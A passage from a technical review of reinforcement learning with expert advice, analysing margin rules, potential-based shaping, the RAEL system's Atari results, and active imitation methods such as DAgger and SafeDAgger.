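Plisnier and colleagues also consider orders, which the agent must obey. In their example, one action in the first state gives a reward of 1 and the other leads to a second state. The best action there gives a reward of 10, but the expert always orders one that gives −10. Q-learning values the second state at 10, because its update assumes that the agent will take the best action there, so the agent keeps going to that state. SARSA, a related method that learns from the action the agent actually takes next, correctly values the second state at −10 and chooses the reward of 1. A policy-gradient agent also learns to choose the reward of 1. Off-policy learning, which policy reuse requires, is therefore a weakness when the agent cannot refuse advice.

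In a grid world with five rooms, 700 pieces of simulated advice led to a slightly better policy than 10,000 simulated punishments, each of which lowered the agent's reward by 5 for a wrong choice.

An expert's own doubts can also determine how much an answer counts. Dagenais and David divide each opinion into belief b, disbelief d and uncertainty u, which add up to 1, and convert it into a probability:

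P = b + a · u

The base rate a is the probability of the action without any advice, which is 0.25 if there are four actions. A fully certain recommendation raises the probability to 1, one with an uncertainty of 0.5 raises it to 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.625, and one with an uncertainty of 1 leaves it at 0.25. The agent then merges this opinion with its own policy.

### Raising the value of the advised action

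Golivand and colleagues combine their action rule with a second rule that changes the Q-values. After taking an advised action, the agent makes the usual Q-learning update. It then raises the action's value, if necessary, to a small margin δ above every alternative:

Q(s, a_adv) ← max[Q(s, a_adv), max Q(s, a) + δ]

The inner maximum is over all the other actions. Suppose the advised action has a value of 0.5 after the usual update and the other two have values of 0.8 and 0.2. With a margin of 0.05, the advised action's value rises to 0.85. If its value had already been 0.9, it would not have changed.

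The agent's own policy now matches the advice, so the agent can follow it for several steps in a row. On the five-move ladder, the agent goes up at least 90% of the time at each step, so it makes all five moves in a row at least 59% of the time.

The printed rule covers one advised action. Applying it separately to two preferred actions can make their values keep overtaking each other, rising from 0.85 to 0.90 to 0.95 and so on without limit. Two stored rules that recommend different actions in the same state have the same effect. Measuring the margin only against actions that no rule recommends prevents this.

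The margin rule fails the test. Assume a learning rate of 0.5, and that the agent has already learned the correct values of 0 for the advised action and 1 for the other:

1. The agent follows the advice and receives nothing. The usual update leaves the advised action at 0, and the margin rule raises it to 1.05.
2. The agent's own policy now prefers the advised action. It takes that action again and receives nothing. The update halves the value to 0.525, and the margin rule restores it to 1.05.
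3. The same thing happens on every later visit.

With the same exploration and advice rates as before, the agent now takes the wrong action on 95% of visits instead of 55%. Lowering the advice rate doesn't help, because the margin rule applies whenever the agent takes the advised action, even if its own policy chose it. When training ends and exploration stops, the agent takes the wrong action every time.

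The error also spreads to earlier states. With a discount factor of 0.9, moving into this state appears to be worth 0.945, so an agent would choose it over a route worth 0.5 and receive nothing.

Golivand and colleagues' claim that the agent isn't forced to follow poor advice and can adapt to feedback from the environment is true of their action rule, but not of the two rules together. In practice, their agent fits regression trees to stored values, and older, lower values may sometimes pull the advised action's value below its rival's. But that would be a side effect of averaging, not a response to the missing reward. They did not test the two rules separately, so it is unclear whether the agent needs the margin.

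### Making the margin soft again

The margin has to keep shrinking below zero, because at zero the rule would still raise a bad advised action to a tie with the best one. At −0.2, the rule raises the advised action only to 0.8, so the better action keeps the higher value.

Alternatively, the agent can raise the value only part of the way, with a weight w that reflects its trust in the advice. With w = 0.5, the advised action in the test case settles at 0.7. The usual update halves this to 0.35, and the partial lift then moves it halfway from 0.35 to 1.05, which returns it to 0.7. The better action still has the higher value.

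A third option is to let the advice expire after a set number of rounds or uses. An agent that stores its Q-values in a table would then recover after one more try, when the bad action's value falls from 1.05 to 0.525. Golivand and colleagues' agent would recover more slowly because it stores the raised values as training data, without the reward or the next state. A builder who wants advice to expire should store both and recalculate the values.

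All these schedules raise the question of how fast the advice should fade. Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, keep advice in a second value function, separate from the Q-values, and call their method policy invariant explicit shaping (PIES). The agent picks the action with the highest total of

Q(s, a) + ξ · A(s, a)

where A is the value according to the expert and ξ falls in equal steps from 1 to 0. If A favours the wrong action in the test case by 3, the agent takes it while ξ is above one third. With ξ falling to zero over 50 episodes, that is about the first 34 episodes. After that, the agent takes the better action, and its Q-values have been free of the expert's influence throughout.

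In a four-cell grid, PIES agents found the shortest route even when the expert rewarded moves away from the goal. But the best schedule lasted 5 episodes for this misleading expert and 50 for a helpful one, and a builder usually won't know in advance which kind they have.

In *Bandit-Based Policy Invariant Explicit Shaping for Incorporating External Advice in Reinforcement Learning*, Satsangi and Behboudian (2023) let the agent learn from its returns whether to follow the advice. In the simplest version, the agent tosses a coin before each episode to choose between the advice and its own policy, and it permanently drops the advice once the average return from following it is lower than that of its own policy.

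This can take a while because the agent's early failures lower its average return. Suppose the advice always brings a return of 0.6, while the agent's own return climbs steadily from 0 to 1 over its first 100 episodes and then stays there. The agent's own policy becomes better than the advice after 60 of those episodes, but its average doesn't pass 0.6 until the 125th, or about the 250th episode overall. The paper's more elaborate versions estimate how much each option will improve. Averaging only recent episodes would also make the agent react faster, but the agent would more often drop good advice because of bad luck.

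These methods judge the expert as a whole. An agent with five rules should judge each one separately, so that one bad rule doesn't discredit four good ones. It could keep a second set of Q-values learned from rewards alone and drop a rule if the advised action is clearly worse by those values in most of the states the rule covers. To learn those values, the agent has to keep trying the alternatives to the advised action. If there are two actions and the margin is in force, an agent with an exploration rate of 0.1 tries the other action only once in every 20 visits on average.

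### The ladder failure

Golivand and colleagues found that sensible advice can do harm. In a version of Kangaroo without enemies, the mother kangaroo has to climb ladders to reach her baby, and the agent learned to play almost perfectly without help. The researchers then gave it a rule before training to go up whenever it was on a ladder, which they implemented by raising the Q-value of that action. The agent started climbing down the ladder so that it could climb up again, and it got stuck in this loop.

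A simplified ladder shows how a margin can cause this. Suppose the top is one move from the ladder, and continuing from the top is worth 1. With a discount factor of 0.99, going up is worth 0.99. Going down and getting back on the ladder takes two moves, so it is worth 0.99² × 0.99 = 0.970. With a margin of 0.05, the rule raises the value of going up to 0.970 + 0.05 = 1.020. Stepping back onto the ladder from the top is then worth 0.99 × 1.020 = 1.010, which is more than continuing, so the agent turns back.

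After that, the inflated value of going up raises the value of going down, which leads back to the ladder, and the rule then raises the value of going up again. That value levels off at δ/(1 − γ²), or about 2.5, although the agent collects no reward.

A lower discount factor helps, but only if the reward is close. At 0.9, going up is worth 0.9 and going down first is worth only 0.73, so the margin doesn't raise either value. Stepping back onto the ladder from the top is worth 0.81, which is less than continuing, so the agent goes on to the goal. If the goal is 14 moves further away, continuing is worth only 0.23. The margin then gradually inflates the value of going up to 0.26, which makes stepping back worth 0.24, so the agent loops again.

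The researchers also measured what they call policy fidelity, the share of rules from a reference list that each trained agent followed. Without enemies, the agent followed all three rules with no help, with only the prior advice, and with only extra rewards for progress. With both prior advice and extra rewards, it followed two, so fidelity fell from 100% to 67%. With a monkey in the game, it followed one of four rules (25%) in all four conditions.

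The drop to 67% corresponds to a single rule. The perfect score for prior advice alone is also hard to reconcile with the loop. It may arise because an agent that keeps climbing the same ladder still obeys a rule to go up.

Golivand and colleagues conclude that in simple environments no advice is often better than the risk of imperfect advice, and that in harder ones agents should ask for help when they need it. The simplified ladder suggests that the problem comes more from the margin than from the timing of the advice. An agent that asked for the same rule halfway through training and applied it in the same way could fall into the same loop.

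### How potential-based shaping avoids loops

Extra rewards have caused similar loops for decades. Behboudian and colleagues describe an agent from 1998 that was learning to ride a bicycle to a goal. Its extra reward seemed reasonable, but the agent learned to ride in circles to collect it repeatedly. Griffith and colleagues had the same problem when they turned feedback into rewards. Their Frogger agent could get stuck in endless loops when the reward for a correct action was above 1, and their Pac-Man agent moved back and forth between two cells until the ghost approached.

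On a ladder, a bonus of 1 for every climb and no penalty for going down makes endless climbing worth about 50 at a discount factor of 0.99. Potential-based shaping removes this profit. The builder gives each state a potential Φ(s), a number for how promising it is, and the agent receives the discounted change in potential as an extra reward:

F(s, s′) = γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

If the foot of the ladder has a potential of 0 and the top has a potential of 1, climbing gives a reward of 0.99 and going back down gives a penalty of 1. The penalty comes one step later, so it is discounted to 0.99 and cancels the reward.

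Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, explains why this works for every route. When the agent adds up the discounted extra rewards over T steps, each potential in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and only the ends remain:

γᵀ · Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

In a task that never ends, the first term shrinks to zero if the potentials are bounded, leaving −Φ(s₀). This amount is the same for every policy, so the best policy stays the best. If episodes end, the final state must have a potential of zero. Otherwise the agent may learn to finish in a state with a high potential even if the real reward there is poor.

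*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) proved that this form of extra reward never changes which policies are optimal. It also proved that no other form that depends on transitions has this guarantee unless the builder knows something about the task's transitions or rewards.

A potential defined on states can make a state attractive, such as the top of a ladder, but it can't directly recommend an action. Recommending an action requires a potential Φ(s, a) for each action in a state, which *Shaping Advice in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls nonuniform advice. The learned Q-values are then too low by Φ(s, a), which differs between actions, so the agent must add the potential back before comparing them.

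*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) showed that shaping with a potential leads to the same updates as using the potential for the initial Q-values. This suggests a simple alternative to the margin rule, which is to raise the advised action's value once, when the answer arrives, and then let ordinary learning updates change it. In the test case, a starting value of 2 falls to 1 after the first try and 0.5 after the second, and from then on the agent prefers the better action. This works best when the agent keeps its Q-values in a table, since refitting a network or a set of trees can erase the initial values.

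With active queries, the potential changes whenever an answer arrives. Bahrpeyma notes that the guarantee still holds if the agent uses the current state's potential as of when it leaves that state and the next state's potential as of when it arrives there. Mixing potentials from different stages of training when replaying old experience can break the guarantee.

Learning a potential from arbitrary advice is also difficult. An earlier method that did this was claimed to leave the best policy unchanged, but Behboudian and colleagues found an error in the proof and showed that bad advice could permanently mislead the agent. Their correction restored the guarantee but slowed learning even when the advice was good, which led them to develop PIES.

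In practice, many builders do without the guarantee. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* reports that most successful uses of reinforcement learning in robotics relied on simpler extra rewards.

### Penalties for ignoring advice

An agent that learns by minimising a loss can include a penalty for departing from advice. The penalty can be fixed, or the agent can adjust it during training. *Multi-Preference Actor Critic* (2019) does the latter with a Lagrange multiplier λ, a weight that rises while the agent breaks a constraint. For a single piece of advice, the loss is

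−J(π) + λ · [D(π) − d]

where J is the expected return, D measures how far the policy departs from the advice, and d is the departure the builder allows. After each update, λ increases if D is above d and decreases, but never below zero, if D is below it.

Suppose the builder allows the agent to ignore the advice on 20% of visits, and λ is the penalty for ignoring it. In the test case, the advice is wrong, and following it loses 1 unit of reward per visit. While λ is below 1, the agent does better by ignoring the advice, so λ rises. When λ is above 1, the agent does better by obeying, so λ falls. λ settles at 1, and the agent takes the wrong action on 80% of visits. If the wrong action lost 10 units of reward, λ would settle at 10 and the agent would still obey on 80% of visits.

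*Multi-Preference Actor Critic* describes these constraints as soft, since the policy can stray from them if that brings a better return. In the long run, however, the agent can stray only as far as d allows, however bad the advice is. A fixed penalty of 0.5 would pass the test, because ignoring the advice gains 1. A cap on λ would have the same effect. (Some forms of inverse reinforcement learning use slack variables for a similar purpose.)

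In the paper's experiments with human demonstrations on Atari games, tight limits occasionally made the multiplier λ grow so large that the penalty dominated the loss. Even so, constraints based on six episodes from a non-expert player helped the agent learn Ms. Pac-Man faster. A steadily rising λ is also a useful warning that the agent is giving up more and more reward to follow the advice.

### Storing the expert's actions as data

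The softest method adds the expert's actions to the agent's stored experience, and the agent learns from them as it does from its own. *Multi-Preference Actor Critic* mentions earlier work that mixed demonstrations with the agent's own episodes in this way. The method passes the test immediately because the stored outcome of the advised action is a reward of 0.

An answer such as "move up" has no reward or next state, so it isn't an experience until the agent carries out the action or the expert demonstrates it. The agent will also rarely sample expert steps if it has stored many more of its own. If 25 of 10,000 stored steps come from the expert and the agent learns from random batches of 32, about one batch in 13 contains any expert steps. Reserving 10% of each batch for expert steps makes the agent learn from each of them 40 times as often.

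Like any answer given without a reason, a stored step also doesn't show which other states require the same action. With a budget of five questions, storing steps therefore works better alongside a rule than instead of one. The agent can follow the rule some of the time and use the stored rewards to check whether the rule is reliable.

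## The parts together: the RAEL system and its results

Golivand and colleagues combined all these parts in Relational Active Advice Elicitation (RAEL), a system they published in October 2025. Its results are promising, but they are stronger evidence that advice helps than that the agent asks good questions.

### From a screen to a list of facts

A RAEL agent receives a list of facts, which are the predicates that hold at that moment, rather than the grid of pixels that a standard Atari agent receives. In Blocks World, where the task is to stack all the blocks into one tower, a typical fact is on(block1, block2). Anything missing from the list counts as false.

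A rule about on(X, Y) applies to any pair of blocks, so the agent can use it with more blocks than it trained on. A network with one input for each ordered pair would need 20 inputs for five blocks and 42 for seven. Das, Natarajan and colleagues (2020) introduced RAEL's learning method in *Fitted Q-Learning for Relational Domains*. They trained it on three to five blocks and tested it on six and seven. It built the tower within two moves of the optimum in 82% of tests.

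For the Atari games, the objects come from a program that Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2023) describe in *OCAtari*. The program can find objects by filtering the screen by color and position. In Pong, for example, the opponent's paddle has the same color as the score, but only the paddle appears between the white lines. The program can also read the console's 128 bytes of memory, once researchers have worked out which bytes hold which positions. Reading the memory is about 50 times faster and finds objects that blink or overlap. Both methods list each object's type, position, size and color, and sometimes a value such as the oxygen level.

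For these games, RAEL relied on code people had already written to supply the structure, although Golivand and colleagues present it as able to learn from unstructured data. Finding objects without such code is harder. On seven Atari games, reading the memory had an average F1 score of 93.9%, while two neural networks that discover objects for themselves scored 77.3% and 31.5%. F1 penalizes both missed and false detections. Missed objects can hurt performance. *BlendRL* (Shindo, Delfosse and colleagues, 2024) reports that a similar agent's performance dropped significantly when objects were hidden from it at random during tests.

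The last step turns coordinates into facts. For example, the player might count as "on a ladder" if the horizontal distance to it is below some threshold. Golivand and colleagues count at least 60 different images in which the player is within ten steps to the left of a ladder, and all of them become the single fact "left of a ladder". The agent needs less practice because it has so few states to learn about, but it can't distinguish two situations with the same facts, even when they require different actions.

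### Fitting Q-values with trees

In each round, RAEL uses the Q-learning update and the adjustments for advice to calculate a target value for every step the agent has just taken. It then fits a function that predicts these targets from the facts and the action. This approach, called fitted Q-learning, turns reinforcement learning into a series of ordinary prediction problems.

The function consists of relational regression trees, with a separate set for each type of action. A tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the facts and ends in a leaf that holds a value. In Das and colleagues' parcel-delivery task, the first test for the action "unload" is whether a truck is in the destination city, and the value is highest if it is.

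A single small tree is a crude fit, so the method adds more trees, each predicting the error left by the earlier ones. This is called boosting. The table shows an invented example with two trees for the action "move up" in Seaquest.

| Oxygen low? | Diver above? | Target | First tree | Error left | Second tree | Sum of trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 8 | 9 | −1 | −1.5 | 7.5 |
| Yes | Yes | 10 | 9 | 1 | 1.5 | 10.5 |
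| No | Yes | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| No | No | 0 | 2 | −2 | −1.5 | 0.5 |

The first tree tests only the oxygen level and predicts the average target in each group. The second tests only for a diver and predicts the average remaining error. Their sum is within 0.5 of every target, while the first tree alone is off by 1 or 2.

Das and colleagues used five to ten trees per round. Over ten runs, boosting beat a single tree on three of four tasks, but on the stacking task the gap (82% against 76%) was well within the variation between runs.

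### One round of RAEL

Each round has six steps:

1. The agent plays a set number of training episodes. At every step it explores, follows stored advice or follows its own policy, and then stores the facts, the action and the updated value.
2. It fits new trees to the stored values.
3. It plays evaluation episodes with the new trees and records the states it visits.
4. It calculates the entropy of its policy in each of those states.
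5. If any of the budget B is left, it shows the expert the state with the highest entropy. The expert names the preferred actions and can also mark the facts that justify them.
6. It stores the answer and lowers B by one.

Step 5 may not single out one state. States that end in the same leaves have exactly the same Q-values, so many can tie for the highest entropy. Early in training, before the agent has found any reward, nearly all states may tie. Golivand and colleagues give no rule for breaking ties.

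The algorithm also lets the agent ask about the same state twice, unless the builder excludes states that stored advice already covers. Suppose a state has two actions with equal Q-values, and advice raises one of them by a margin of 0.05. At a softmax temperature of 1, the entropy falls only from 0.6931 to 0.6928, so the state may stay at the top of the ranking. At a temperature of 0.01, the entropy falls to 0.04, and the agent asks about a different state. Golivand and colleagues report neither the temperature nor the margin.

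### Returns after 300,000 steps

Golivand and colleagues tested RAEL on Kangaroo with a budget of three questions, and on Seaquest and Blocks World with a budget of five. They chose these budgets by hand and reported no results for others. They also removed some threats, such as falling coconuts in Kangaroo and missiles in Seaquest, and added a large penalty for being punched by a monkey or running out of oxygen.

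The table compares RAEL's average return after 300,000 training steps with that of three other methods in the two Atari games. Neural PPO trains a network on pixels with proximal policy optimization, a standard policy-gradient method. NUDGE learns weights for a set of logical rules. BlendRL combines such rules with a neural network that takes over when an enemy is close.

| Method | Kangaroo | Seaquest |
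|---|---|---|
| Neural PPO | 0 | 0 |
| NUDGE | 0 | 20.2 ± 18.6 |
| BlendRL | 0 | 0 |
| RAEL without conditions | 51 | 40 |
| RAEL with conditions | 55 | 110 |

RAEL evidently learns much faster at first, but 300,000 steps is very little training for the other methods. Shindo and colleagues trained BlendRL for 20 million steps, more than 60 times as many. Their version updates its policy after taking 128 steps in each of 512 parallel games, or 65,536 steps in total. If Golivand and colleagues kept these settings, BlendRL had updated its policy only four times when they measured its return.

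Golivand and colleagues attribute NUDGE's score of zero in Kangaroo to its difficulty with complex situations, such as nearby enemies. Shindo and colleagues' results suggest that the cause was short training instead. In their experiments, with full training and the enemies present, NUDGE scored 3,058 in Kangaroo and only 64 in Seaquest.

RAEL's returns are hard to judge. A random player scores 100 in the full version of Kangaroo and about 216 in the full version of Seaquest, but the modified games remove threats and add penalties, so those scores are a poor baseline. A random player's return in the modified games would have been a better baseline. The closest available comparison is Shindo and colleagues' test of a fully trained BlendRL agent with enemies disabled, in which the agent's returns were 187 ± 120 in Kangaroo and 113 ± 106 in Seaquest. RAEL came close to BlendRL's Seaquest return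 with a small fraction of the training, which is encouraging, although the two versions of the game probably differ.

RAEL's returns are reported without error bars or the number of runs. If each version had three runs, and returns in both games varied as much as NUDGE's did in Seaquest, the 70-point benefit of conditions in Seaquest would be about 4.6 standard errors, so it is probably real. The 4-point benefit in Kangaroo would be about a quarter of a standard error, so it could easily be chance.

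It is also unclear what the weaker version of RAEL received. It is labelled only as lacking abstractions, which suggests that it still had advice about actions. But in the text, Golivand and colleagues attribute the improvement over it to external advice. Their learning curves are clearer. In both Atari games, agents with either form of advice did better than those with none, and those with conditions improved fastest. In Blocks World, agents that asked questions had higher and steadier rewards than those that did not.

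### Which rules the agents followed

Policy fidelity, the share of reference rules that an agent follows, also rose when agents could ask for advice.

| Advice | Kangaroo with monkey | Seaquest |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 21% |
| Given before training | 25% | Not tested |
| On request, actions only | 75% | 44% |
| On request, with conditions | 100% | 75% |

The differences are large, but GPT-5 wrote the reference rules, so the percentages measure agreement with a language model's description of good play. Some of the agreement may also come directly from the advice. In Kangaroo, the agent followed one of the four rules without advice and all four after three questions with conditions, which is what would happen if each answer supplied a missing rule. RAEL raises the value of advised actions, so an agent can follow a rule from the advice without having learned that it works. A stricter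 test would count only rules that the expert had not mentioned.

The three Seaquest percentages can't come from simple counts over a short list, because the shortest list that could produce all three has 48 rules. They are more likely averages over several runs or partial scores, and either way a measure of their spread would help.

In Kangaroo, advice on request worked better than advice given in advance, but the difference may be due more to the content of the advice than to its timing. RAEL uses up its questions in the first three rounds, so the answers arrive hardly later than advice given before training. Golivand and colleagues' example of prior advice is the single rule about ladders that led to the loop, and they don't say whether both groups received the same number of rules.

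High returns don't always mean that an agent is progressing through a game. *Boosting Deep Reinforcement Learning using Pretraining with Logical Options* (Ye, Chau and colleagues, 2026) reports that two standard neural agents scored over 14,000 in Kangaroo, about five times the human score listed by Shindo and colleagues, without ever reaching the second floor. They stayed at the bottom and collected points for punching monkeys. Ye and colleagues discovered this by recording how often the agents reached each floor. The same measure would suit RAEL better than fidelity, since it needs no reference rules and would immediately show when an agent was stuck on a ladder.

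### Whether entropy picks good questions

Golivand and colleagues did not compare an agent that asks about high-entropy states with one that asks the same number of questions about random states. That comparison would test whether choosing questions by entropy helps.

In Kangaroo, the choice may hardly matter. If the agent has only the three ladder predicates, three questions about different states would cover everything, in any order. Adding a monkey may not add many states, and an answer with a condition can cover several of them. Entropy is more likely to help in a task with hundreds of distinct states and a budget of five queries.

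Liu, Li and Klinkner (2026) ran the missing comparison in *SynAct*, a similar system for language-model agents that do tasks such as querying databases. The agent attempts each training task eight times, and the system selects a fixed number of decisions to show to an expert, here a stronger language model. The expert writes a short rule and describes the mistake the rule prevents. The agent's weights don't change.

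SynAct selects decisions where the choice of action seems to affect the outcome. If A is the action and O is the way the attempt ends, the score is

I(A; O) = H(O) − Σ p(a) · H(O|a)

where H(O) is the entropy of the outcomes and H(O|a) is their entropy among attempts that took action a. Suppose four of the eight attempts choose one action and four choose another. If each action always leads to its own outcome, the score is 1 bit. If all eight attempts end the same way, it is 0. The entropy of the actions is 1 bit in both cases, so it can't tell a decision that matters from one that doesn't. The score also works when every attempt fails, provided they fail in different ways.

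In eight test settings, this score raised accuracy by an average of 12.5 percentage points, compared with 8.2 points for random selection and 6.8 for action entropy. Under the final test protocol, however, all the selection rules led to indistinguishable gains after one round of advice. The expert sees all the selected decisions together and writes one rule for the most common mistakes, and a random sample would probably reveal those mistakes too.

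These agents differ from RAEL's in many ways, so the result doesn't settle whether entropy works in Seaquest. But it shows that a system can benefit a lot from an expert even if its method of choosing questions adds nothing.

RAEL could use SynAct's score, since its agents encounter the same list of facts repeatedly. It would have to compute the score from training episodes, where the agent explores, because in evaluation the agent always takes the same action in a given state. The score would be high if moving up at low oxygen usually saves the submarine and moving left usually doesn't. It would be near zero for two equally good routes to a diver.

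Liu and colleagues also limit the damage from rules that are too broad. The agent first attempts a task without the rule. It retries with the rule only if it fails and a check finds the mistake the rule is meant to prevent. In database tasks, applying the rule every time turned 32 to 36 successes into failures. The restricted version caused no such failures, and can't, because the agent stops once it succeeds. This requires a reliable way to recognize success and a chance to retry after failure, which is possible in a game but not for a robot that could fall down a staircase.

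### Later work on the same games

No later version or independent replication of RAEL seems to have appeared. Ye and colleagues, including RAEL co-author Kristian Kersting, took a different approach to Kangaroo and Seaquest, giving their agents guidance at the start and later removing it.

During pretraining, a set of logical rules chooses between ready-made skills such as "climb up", and a neural network learns alongside them. The network then trains on the game alone. In Kangaroo, the final agent scored about 132,000, versus 14,592 for the same kind of network without pretraining. In Seaquest, pretraining brought no clear benefit, which Ye and colleagues think may be due to imperfect rules or skills.

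The Kangaroo result shows that early advice can help a great deal if the agent can later depart from it, so the ladder failure is not a general argument against advice before training. But someone has to write the rules and train every skill first, which takes far more work than answering three questions. Nobody seems to have tested whether a few well-chosen questions could replace that preparation.

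RAEL would also need to deal with the threats that Golivand and colleagues removed. They suggest that logical reasoning may be too slow for dangerous moments and that a neural network should handle those, as in BlendRL. Such an agent could save its questions for calmer decisions, such as when to surface or which ladder to take, where an expert has time to think and a rule is likely to apply again.

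## Asking for demonstrations: active imitation learning

An imitation learner has no reward to learn from, so it queries the expert only for the action they would take in a given state. Researchers have studied this setting longer than budgeted advice, and its learners typically make hundreds or thousands of queries rather than three or five.

### Why small errors grow

Behavioural cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, trains a classifier on an expert's recorded demonstrations to predict the expert's action in each state. The demonstrations cover only the states that the expert reaches, but the learner can reach others when it acts for itself. If a learner trained to drive this way drifts towards the kerb, it enters a position that the expert never demonstrated. It is then more likely to make another mistake, which takes it further from the states in the demonstrations.

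Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give a limit on the damage. If a learner disagrees with the expert in a fraction ε of the states the expert visits, and each of the T steps in an episode costs between 0 and 1, then

C(π) ≤ C(π*) + T²ε

where C is the expected total cost and π* is the expert's policy. The square arises because a mistake can happen at any of the T steps and spoil all the steps after it.

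Suppose a learner on a mountain path takes a wrong step 0.1% of the time and never finds its way back. It spends an average of 4.9 steps off the path in a 100-step episode and 18.8 in a 200-step one, so doubling the episode length almost quadruples the number of steps off the path. If it could recover immediately, the averages would be 0.1 and 0.2.

### Labelling the states the learner visits

Ross and colleagues' remedy is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

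1. The expert performs the task, and the learner trains on the recording.
2. The learner performs the task itself and records the states it visits.
3. The expert names the right action in every one of those states.
4. The learner adds the answers to all its earlier data and retrains.

The learner repeats the last three steps and keeps the policy that does best in validation. The driver that drifts towards the kerb now learns to steer back.

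DAgger's guarantee is roughly uTε instead of T²ε. Here ε is the error rate on the states the learner visits, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If a driver can correct a mistake within a few steps, u is small. If a wrong step leads over a cliff, u can be as large as T, and the guarantee is no better than the one for cloning.

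The expert has to label every state, so 100 episodes of 1,000 steps require 100,000 labels. Zhang and Cho (2016), in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, ran DAgger in a racing simulator and collected up to 390,000 states per round, or 3.6 hours of driving at 30 frames per second. They used a program as the expert and warn that a person would tire quickly and give worse labels. In DAgger the learner does most of the driving, so a human expert has to turn a wheel that has no effect on the car, and people drive badly when the car doesn't respond to their steering.

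### Asking when confidence is low

A learner can save queries by asking only about states it cannot handle. Confidence-based autonomy, which predates DAgger, does this while the learner practises. Chernova and Veloso (2014), in *Interactive Policy Learning through Confidence-Based Autonomy*, a paper that first appeared in 2009, have the learner pause and ask in two situations:

- **The state is unfamiliar.** The nearest demonstrated state is more than three times as far away as demonstrated states are from their own nearest neighbours on average.
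- **The choice is ambiguous.** The classifier's confidence is below a threshold, which equals its average confidence when it misclassifies demonstrations held back for testing. If it made three such mistakes with confidences of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, it asks whenever its confidence is below 0.7. Each boundary between actions has its own threshold.

The classifier's confidence alone would not be enough to decide when to ask for a demonstration. If the demonstrations form a ring around an empty region, many classifiers are most confident in the middle of that region.

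Chernova and Veloso tested the method on a simulated highway, where a car had to weave through slower traffic. One teacher supplied the demonstrations by keyboard. They measured collisions as the percentage of time steps the car spent touching another vehicle.

| Who chose the demonstrations | Demonstrations | Collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher, in advance | 1,300 | 2.7% |
| Learner, one fixed threshold | 1,008 | 3.8% |
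| Learner, several adjustable thresholds | 504 | 1.9% |
| Teacher, correcting mistakes | 547 | 0% |
| Learner and teacher together | 703 | 0% |

Every method started from the same 300 demonstrations, so the learner with adjustable thresholds chose only 204 more, while the teacher chose 1,000. That is good evidence for letting the learner choose, although it comes from a single teacher.

However, the learner still hit other cars, because it does not ask for help when it is confident but wrong. Corrections from the teacher fixed this, and corrections alone took fewer demonstrations than combining them with the learner's requests. But the teacher had to watch constantly, with the simulation slowed from five frames per second to two, and could correct a mistake only after it happened. Letting mistakes happen would be unacceptable on a real road, which is the best argument for having the learner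 ask as well.

### Borrowing the query rules of classifiers

Judah, Fern and Dietterich (2012), in *Active Imitation Learning via Reduction to I.I.D. Active Learning*, looked for a way to reuse the query rules that already worked for classifiers. Those rules assume that the learner can choose from a pool of realistic examples. An imitation learner lacks such a pool because it does not know which states the expert would visit, and finding out would mean asking the expert at every step. If it chooses from all possible states instead, it may ask what to do in a state where no action can help, such as on a bicycle that is already certain to fall.

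Their practical algorithm, RAIL-DW, uses a simulator to build a realistic pool:

1. The learner draws five random samples from the answers it has so far and trains a policy on each.
2. It runs the five policies in the simulator and collects the states they visit.
3. It scores each state by multiplying two numbers: the density of visited states around it, and the entropy of the five policies' votes on what to do there.
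4. It asks about the state with the highest score, then starts again.

Suppose 10% of visits fall in a region where the policies split four to one, and 2% in a region where they split three to two. The entropies are 0.50 and 0.67, and multiplying each by its region's share of visits gives scores of 0.050 and 0.013. The learner asks about the first region, although it is less uncertain there. The simulator does not have to supply a reward.

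Judah and colleagues also show why the savings could be large. When the expert's policy belongs to a known class, the number of labels an active classifier needs can grow with the logarithm of 1/error, while a passive one needs a number proportional to 1/error. For an imitation learner that may lose at most L over an episode of T steps, this works out at roughly T · log(T³/L) queries instead of T³/L. With T = 100 and L = 1, that is about 1,400 instead of a million, ignoring constants. (The comparison printed in the paper has a logarithm on both sides, which would make the active learner slightly worse. The passive side should not have one.)

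In experiments with a hand-coded expert, RAIL-DW learned to balance a pole on a cart with 30 to 35 queries, while a learner that queried each state in turn needed about 100. Confidence-based autonomy also learned quickly, but it became confident too early, stopped querying and never reached the best performance. Choosing states at random, or by uncertainty alone from all possible states, worked badly. RAIL-DW did better because it also weighted states by density, and an agent with a reward could weight its queries in the same way.

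### Handing over control

Zhang and Cho's SafeDAgger adds a second classifier that predicts when the learner is about to deviate from the expert. In their driving test, it predicted whether the two steering angles would differ by more than 0.05 on a scale from −1 to 1 (a squared difference of 0.0025). The classifier trains on states that the expert has already labelled, so its predictions require no further queries. When it predicts a larger difference, the expert takes over, and SafeDAgger adds only those states to the training data. RCMP later used a similar handover for a learner that receives a reward.

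After three rounds, the SafeDAgger driver completed the test tracks perfectly, with and without traffic. DAgger improved more slowly, although both methods added 70,000 examples to their training data. DAgger's examples were a random sample of the states it had visited, so this is close to a comparison between chosen questions and the same number of random ones, which is missing for RAEL. But the expert's interventions also changed which states the learner reached, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of choosing the questions.

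Handing control to the expert made driving safer even before any of these rounds. With the safety classifier, a cloned driver already drove perfectly, with the expert in control 7% of the time on empty roads and 11% in traffic. But the expert must be ready to take over at any moment. Hou, Hindriks and colleagues, whose EARLY method asks for whole episodes, object that this tires people and leads to errors when they have to react suddenly.

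*EnsembleDAgger* (Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2018) argues that a single fixed limit on the gap between the learner's and expert's actions is too strict on an open road and too loose next to a wall. Its method lets the learner act only if this gap is small and the variance across the learner's ensemble is low. High variance suggests an unfamiliar state, which is more likely to be dangerous because experts tend to avoid danger. In the paper's experiments, limiting only the variance produced a better policy than limiting only the gap, for the same loss of safety.

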